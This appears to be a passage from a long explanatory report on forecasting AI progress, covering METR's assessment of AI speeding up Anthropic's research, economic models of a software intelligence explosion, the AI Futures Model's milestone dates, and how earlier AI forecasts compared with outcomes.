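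The gap between private and public evidence mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

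In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators examine the evidence METR could not publish.

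## Models of AI improving AI

METR's finding that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research does not show whether the speed-up will grow. Better AI adds to the research effort, which helps produce still better AI, but each improvement also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find, leaving harder ones. Economists who study innovation use a standard equation to weigh these two effects. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research, start from a version of this equation.

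### One equation, several shapes of growth

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much computing power it saves, so that when S doubles the same chips can do twice as much. Let L be research effort. The equation is

growth rate of S = g · L^λ · S^(−β).

The growth rate is proportional, such as 10% a month, and g is a constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the same equation, with compute for experiments in place of L, to study a slowdown in computing power. In both models, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

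If effort is constant and β is 1, each doubling of S halves its growth rate, so S grows linearly, gaining the same amount every year. If effort grows exponentially, S eventually grows exponentially too, at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. For example, if λ/β is 2 and effort doubles every year, software would double every six months.

Once AI does all the research, a company that doubles S can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). That factor is about 1.07 if λ − β is 0.1, so growth keeps speeding up, and about 0.93 if λ − β is −0.1, so growth gradually slows. When λ/β = 1, the extra researchers from each doubling exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the growth rate stays constant.

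| Who does the research | Condition | Growth of S |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people | β = 1 | Linear |
| A workforce that grows exponentially | β above 0 | Exponential |
| AI, in proportion to S | λ/β below 1 | Slower than exponential |
| AI, in proportion to S | λ/β = 1 | Exponential |
| AI, in proportion to S | λ/β above 1 | Superexponential |

When λ/β is close to 1, these growth curves stay similar for a long time. If S first doubles in a month, ten doublings (a 1,024-fold increase) take 7.5 months when λ − β is 0.1, ten months when it is zero and 14 months when it is −0.1. A value of λ/β slightly below 1 therefore does not imply a plateau.

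The equation sets no limit on how much software can improve, although a real limit must exist. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* predicts that the feedback will weaken as AI approaches the theoretical limit of what a given amount of hardware can do. If current systems are far from that limit, the feedback could stay strong for a while.

### Estimates of the ratio

Forecasters can estimate λ/β from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. The equivalent ratio for the chip industry under Moore's law was about 5, since chip density doubled about five times as often as research effort did. Growth was only exponential despite this high ratio because the denser chips did not do the research themselves.

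Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies the method to AI. They collected estimates of how long software took to become twice as efficient. The doubling time was 15 to 16 months in image recognition, four to six months in translation, and about eight months for training language models, with an uncertainty interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, but that decline also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running language models.

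With a six-month doubling time, λ/β is above 1 if research effort has grown less than fourfold a year. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. Their efficiency figures leave out new abilities, such as following instructions, which may have mattered more than doing the same task with less computing power. Counting these abilities would raise the ratio.

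Epoch AI researchers had estimated the ratio for several kinds of software, including a chess program and image recognition, and got values above and below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that the evidence for a ratio above 1 is suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out important features of research. It recommends experiments to measure the returns directly. One reader replied that researchers would learn more by studying the tasks that AI has to automate and the obstacles to automating them, such as how much data AI needs to learn something new.

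### Experiments need chips

The main objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that AI researchers, however numerous, still have to test their ideas. Tests need computing power, and chip factories cannot double their output every few weeks. How serious this limit is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The elasticity that Kwa used for code and other research work, written σ, measures this too. It appears in a common formula for combining two inputs:

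effort = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is computing power for experiments and L is labour, and the two are weighted equally. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. The table shows how research effort changes when labour increases but computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
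|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds to Epoch AI's argument that, if research labour and computing power are complements, an acceleration driven by software can last only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, but noted that complements are common elsewhere in the economy. It cited a study by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited AI labour would raise research effort only about fivefold with computing power fixed.

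Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies. They assembled data on research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula. In the baseline version, compute and labour came out as substitutes. The other version accounted for the growing size of leading models, so that a company whose chips and models both grew tenfold could run no more full-size experiments than before. In that version, they came out as strong complements.

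The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models or can trust only tests close to full size. A fixed stock of chips supports more and more useful tests as software becomes more efficient, but only if small models are enough. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and data from four companies over 11 years can't establish where.

A low elasticity also has odd implications when an input grows by a large factor. The formula treats the inputs symmetrically, so if σ were 0.7 everywhere, a research team with an abacus could gain at most about fivefold from any number of modern chips. The computing power available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and that growth surely helped by more than a factor of five. The elasticity could still be low near today's mix of people and chips, but the manufacturing figure is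 weak evidence for a firm ceiling.

Anthropic's experience is further evidence against the lowest values of σ. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and methods supply 56% of progress, as in the earlier example, then methods must be improving about 2.25 times as fast. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could achieve that. It would take about eight times the labour with σ at 0.7, and about five times with σ at 1. This inference fails if Tadepalli is right that extra chips for experiments caused much of the acceleration.

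### Why fixed chips change the ratio

Growth in computing power also complicates the estimates of λ/β, because past progress came partly from AI companies having more chips for experiments every year. Suppose that the number of researchers doubled each year while compute for experiments grew fourfold, and that the two combine with Ryan Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Total effort would then have grown 2.7-fold a year. If software doubled every six months, λ/β for total effort would be 1.38.

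With the supply of chips fixed, however, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by a factor of only 2^0.55. Growth accelerates if the deciding ratio is above 1, and here it is 0.55 × 1.38, or 0.76. If software instead improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the ratio would be 0.98. Forecasters can therefore reasonably arrive at a ratio on either side of 1 by changing one input slightly.

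The supply of chips will probably grow, allowing more experiments and more AI researchers. In the example with a ratio of 0.76, if computing power grew by just 1.5-fold a year, software growth would eventually settle at roughly tenfold a year, compared with the fourfold assumed for the past. Growth would be faster but still exponential. Full automation of research could therefore speed up progress permanently even if λ/β is too low for an explosion.

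### Davidson's estimates of speed and size

The moment when AI takes over the research may matter more than the dividing line. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

If effort rises 100-fold and λ is 0.5, software improves ten times as fast, so a doubling that used to take six months takes 18 days. The next ten doublings would have taken five years at the old pace. They would now take about four and a half months if β is 0.4, and a little over eight months if β is 0.6, even though λ/β is below 1 in the slower case.

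Growth speeds up much less if experiments hold research back. With σ at 0.7, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies effort by only 3.7, and with λ at 0.5 the growth rate slightly less than doubles. A forecaster judging whether an explosion is possible should therefore consider how well labour can substitute for chips at least as much as diminishing returns.

Davidson then tried to estimate how large the acceleration would be. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year. A summary of the same work, under the same title, gives about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which came from both computing power and software, so better software would have to make up for the missing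 growth in chips. Both estimates apply to the period after full automation and do not predict when it will happen.

An earlier model by Davidson did address timing. In 2023 he added self-improvement to Bio Anchors, Cotra's forecast based on estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would require. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median date for artificial general intelligence from 2053 to 2043. Most of the wait still depended on how far away human-level AI was assumed to be.

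Eth and Davidson name training time as another possible obstacle. A company can discover better methods in days but may need months to train a model that uses them. They think researchers could shorten training runs as methods become more efficient. If researchers used every gain for larger or better models instead, the delay would remain.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project built these effects into a more detailed simulation, the AI Futures Model, which combines human programmers and AI agents into one total of coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as AI becomes more capable. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run. The model also includes research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Better methods increase effective compute, which improves both coding and research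 taste in the next round.

The simulation produces dates for a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than give it up. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

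To predict any of these, the model needs an estimate of how much more capable AI has to become. The original version based that estimate on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether it would be finite. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, uses the uplift AI gives programmers.

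A simplified version of the uplift method has three inputs:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

u₀ is the present uplift and d is the time in which the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles. The remaining input is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo chose a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

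| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift required | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |

All the values come from the August update, but only the May 2028 row uses Kokotajlo's own combination. He treats 1.04, a result from METR's second trial of programmers, as roughly a lower bound. The full model's median for the required uplift is 32. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a present uplift of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. The gain above 1 therefore doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after Lifland and colleagues corrected for Claude Mythos Preview being unusually far above trend.

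If employees consistently exaggerate their gains by the same proportion, the starting point would be too high but the doubling time would not change. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly out of deference to researchers who thought the real one was longer. The three forecasters used the same simulation but applied their own inputs and judgement, and their median dates for the Automated Coder spanned more than two years: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

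*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also describes several gaps in the model. The model assumes that useful training data grows in proportion to improvements in methods, and it leaves out any effect of AI on the design and production of chips. The August version added the time needed to train new models, which made very fast acceleration less likely. Halstead also made a quarter of his simulated runs take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, in case the model omits unavoidable research steps.

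### The calculations of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings imply progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large in November 2026 below 4%.

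If AI gets 80% of the credit for METR's twofold speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale, then AI accounts for a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.74 times. Across METR's plausible range, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 times, the low end of which would have been unremarkable in August.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to find when SAR would arrive.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR date |
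|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | The recent pace continues with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of uplift | Self-reported gains in research labour | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point of capability adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
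| Davidson's simple model | Software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The methods are less independent than the number of rows suggests. Several use Anthropic's own reports, and the filtered model and the research taste extrapolation share most of their structure. Davidson's model assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether λ/β is high enough when the supply of chips is fixed. Cotra similarly argued that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

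The forecasters produced the February date by keeping the old model and its input ranges but discarding every simulated run in which AI had not sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November. This is a reasonable way to update on evidence if the model is broadly right, but the remaining runs are unusual. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and further automation then sped up progress quickly.

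Direct evidence for that level of research taste is mixed. In preliminary work by P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. But models did poorly at designing new AI tests in METR's November evaluation. If AI sped up work at Anthropic by writing code quickly rather than by choosing experiments well, the filter has selected runs in which the speedup has the wrong cause.

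Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, makes the filtered forecast later. Many of the trajectories that met the first condition had a smaller speedup than that in May and then rose more steeply to 1.7. The February date therefore depends partly on assuming a smaller speedup in May than the forecasters themselves estimated.

### How close is the milestone?

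The linear extrapolation leaves out further feedback from AI to research, but it still gives a date of 2027. It assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, which is already well above the historical one. Thinking that λ/β is below 1, or that experiments will prevent an explosion, is therefore not enough reason to reject that date. A skeptic would have to argue that the recent pace won't last or that SAR is further away.

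The implied amount of progress remaining before SAR is small. November 2026 to September 2027 is ten months at the recent pace, or about 20 months at half that pace, so SAR would still arrive in mid-2028 if progress fell back to the slower pace immediately. Ten months at the recent slope of Anthropic's capability index would add about 24 points, only slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Most forecasters who expect SAR in the 2030s think that automating research will take a much larger improvement than that, or a kind of improvement that benchmarks do not measure.

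Uncertainty about research taste makes it hard to judge how much further AI has to improve. In August, Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo put the rate at which AI's taste improves with capability at 2.3, 2.69 and 3 on the model's scale. At the lowest rate, AI would take 30% longer to close the same gap in taste than at the highest. They also assumed that the best human researcher's taste makes research about four times as productive as a median researcher's. If that advantage is larger, or depends on experience that models cannot get from short tasks with known answers, AI has further to improve.

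Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks SAR is somewhat less likely than not in 2027, and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a great deal. Lifland and colleagues all expect SAR in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They published quickly and said some modelling errors were possible but unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

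In an analysis they describe as highly preliminary, they have also examined whether different inputs or changes to the model's structure could explain why events differed from its forecasts. Their list of leading explanations starts with the effect of coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone. This fits a choice they had made a year earlier. The version of the model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version had, largely because it projected less acceleration before automation was complete. If nearly complete automation helps much more than the model allowed, the feedback starts earlier, but the final steps to SAR are not necessarily any easier.

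### Is the uplift believable?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the acceleration that the November calculations start from. He uses Greenblatt's formula for research progress to quantify his objection about research compute. Under that formula, if computing power for experiments grew to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI.

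He also asks what a large uplift would be worth to a company. Suppose that AI makes every researcher seven times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponents, losing AI would be as bad as cutting compute for experiments to

7^(−0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.09

of its present level. Anthropic should therefore be willing to lose 91% of that compute rather than give up its models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree.

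OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Under the same assumptions, this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. The comparison with larger estimates is not quite fair, because these answers come from another company and measure only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant. Still, asking researchers what resources they would give up probably produces more careful answers than informally polling them on how many times faster they feel.

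Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's public models caught up in autumn 2026, although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal models were now the main source of progress, a company that was behind should have fallen further behind. This evidence is weaker because DeepMind has ample computing power and talented researchers, and because outsiders can't compare the companies' unreleased models.

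If the uplift is smaller than METR's figures imply, the filtered model's February date loses most of its support. The linear extrapolation loses less support because it uses Anthropic's recent pace, regardless of what caused it. However, that pace is less likely to last if it depended on extra chips.

### From AI research to other work

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. For that, automated researchers would have to produce, within months, AI that outperforms experts in nearly every other field. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more AI research of the same kind, so any evidence that SAR is near also moves the forecast for TED-AI earlier.

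Tadepalli objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI must first collect data from fields where success is hard to define or slow to appear. Running more AI researchers cannot speed up a year-long drug trial or business project. Automated researchers might find ways to learn from much less data, but the evidence from Anthropic does not show that they can. Someone could accept SAR in 2027 and still expect AI to take several more years to surpass experts in medicine, management or law.

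## What forecasters expect and how past forecasts turned out

Every forecast in the previous section depends on judgement about inputs that nobody has measured. The best check on that judgement is how earlier forecasts turned out. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. Their record on AI's effects outside tests is more mixed, and few of their longer-range forecasts can be checked yet.

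### The AI Digest survey on 2025

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI trends, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 asking people to forecast AI developments in 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some people answered before the news and some after. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

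The 421 participants were not typical of AI researchers or the public. AI Digest found most of them through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

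| Measure | Value when forecasting | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 41% |
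| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. In log-odds, which adjust for the limited room to improve near 100%, models improved almost twice as much as the median forecaster expected on Cybench, about 1.4 times as much on OSWorld, and 0.7 times as much on SWE-bench Verified.

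Some participants' explanations help account for the misses. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly to the limit once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, but the actual scores stayed below 90%. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. Epoch AI found the median was about 30% too low before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the errors partly cancelled out.

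The largest miss was on revenue, which participants underestimated even though they were more bullish than almost anyone about AI capabilities. AI Digest had given them an out-of-date figure for OpenAI, but this explains only part of the miss. Many participants expected the three companies' combined revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion.

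Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration for a fast-moving field. On revenue, only 58% did.

### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together in a tournament on threats to humanity. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters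 had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A habit of expecting little to change probably makes superforecasters more accurate on most questions but less accurate on AI.

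An older tournament shows a similar split within AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting website Metaculus in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in two inputs to AI progress, computing power and the number of research papers.

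The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 or later have already proved too low. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that models reached the experts' 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, soon after the survey closed.

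*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a later survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best 80% time horizon at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

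The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, although eight hours is only 1.2 doublings above their own forecast for December 2026. Together, the two medians imply a doubling time of about seven months during 2026 and more than two years afterwards. Separate medians need not be consistent with each other, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it seems more likely that they answered each question without checking it against the others. METR's estimates for Mythos Preview put its 50% horizon at least five times as high as its 80% horizon. If that ratio still held in November 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about 40 hours, models were already close to an 80% horizon of eight hours.

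The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey cited in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would at least help to solve one by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had expected fast progress, but put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7% because he assumed a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new mathematics.

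Todd also compared types of forecaster over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders overestimated it, though by less than their critics suggest. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months usually arrived in six to 18 months.

The boldest predictions have done worse. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts all three as misses. The site has settled only five forecasts, with one hit, and it picks the most prominent ones, so its score is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI",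 meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027, and that deadline is now close. Ryan Greenblatt had explained in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* why he thought the prediction was unlikely to come true.

Forecasters have even misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who said one or two. By July 2026, the institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that Cowen's estimate was more accurate.

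### Which trend to extend

If experts usually underestimate the pace of progress, extending the current trend may produce better forecasts. In FRI's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that did this. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the program either. Part of the program's success came from questions about slow-moving quantities, so the result is not specific to AI.

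Forecasters who extrapolate a trend must choose which period to base it on, and Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 went wrong at that step. On 14 January, when the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, she predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. She started from the average doubling time since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case the faster recent trend was real.

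Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra did not take that number literally, because the test had so few long tasks. She gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. With ten months left, she no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

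Cotra also gave a reason to expect faster growth at long horizons. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project divides fairly well into pieces of a week or two. An agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, with other agents dividing up the work and keeping records. She doubted that this would work completely, because some of those working on the pieces would still need to understand the whole project.

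By November the longest measured horizon was about 40 hours. Cotra's first forecast was too low, although 40 hours is at the edge of her original range. Her revised forecast was probably too high. The November figure is rough, so both conclusions are tentative.

The choice of baseline explains most of both errors. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, METR's three doubling times give these horizons one year later:

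| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

The forecast from the longest trend was half the actual result, and the forecast from the shortest was double it. The middle trend came close, but a forecaster in January had no strong reason to prefer it. In early 2025, Todd made the same mistake as Cotra when he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Both went wrong by treating a recent acceleration as probably noise and expecting a partial return to the long-run average.

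A single large jump is also a poor basis for predicting a trend. After o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% in a month, an analyst at Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, expected the best score to pass 50% comfortably by the end of 2025 and thought 75% was not an unreasonable forecast. The result was 41%.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of fast progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of how AI might come to automate its own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AI this capable could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before.

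The scenario contained enough numbers to be graded, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create it, did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared each prediction for 2025 with events and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about a year and a half. They judged most of the qualitative predictions, such as coding agents that work more like employees than assistants, to be on schedule.

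Some predictions were much closer than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' central trajectory, but at only 66% of the pace in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

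The 65% also depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction is at 84%. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of that last rise came from a change in the grading, which dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that had done so badly.

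By mid-2026 the political parts of the scenario had proved less accurate than the technical ones. In the scenario, China's government had by then merged the country's leading AI projects, and the top American company could keep out major criminal hacking groups, but neither had happened. Actual revenue was far higher than in the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company had $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

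Progress at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace is a strong record for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But that record covers the easy part of the forecast, because the scenario's 2025 and 2026 mostly continue existing trends. The predictions that set it apart from other forecasts concern what happens once AI does most of the research.

### Five sets of dates in twenty months

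The same forecasters have published several revisions since. The table lists their median dates for the Automated Coder, or for the closest milestone they forecast.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with less speed-up before full automation |
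| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon trend, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The November dates are for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later and harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the last shift is larger than the difference between the dates. In August, Lifland gave only a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

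If forecasters use evidence well, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision, because they would already have included any predictable change in their forecast. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, which he wrote in January 2026. Every revision moved the date earlier, which suggests that he was reacting too little to new evidence. He had begun by assuming that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates.

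The swings since then are harder to judge. The AI Futures Project said at the time that the move to later dates in December 2025 came more from a better model of research automation than from events in the world. Eleven months later, METR's evidence pointed to more acceleration before full automation. The new model had reduced that acceleration, so it had made the forecast worse, at least on that point.

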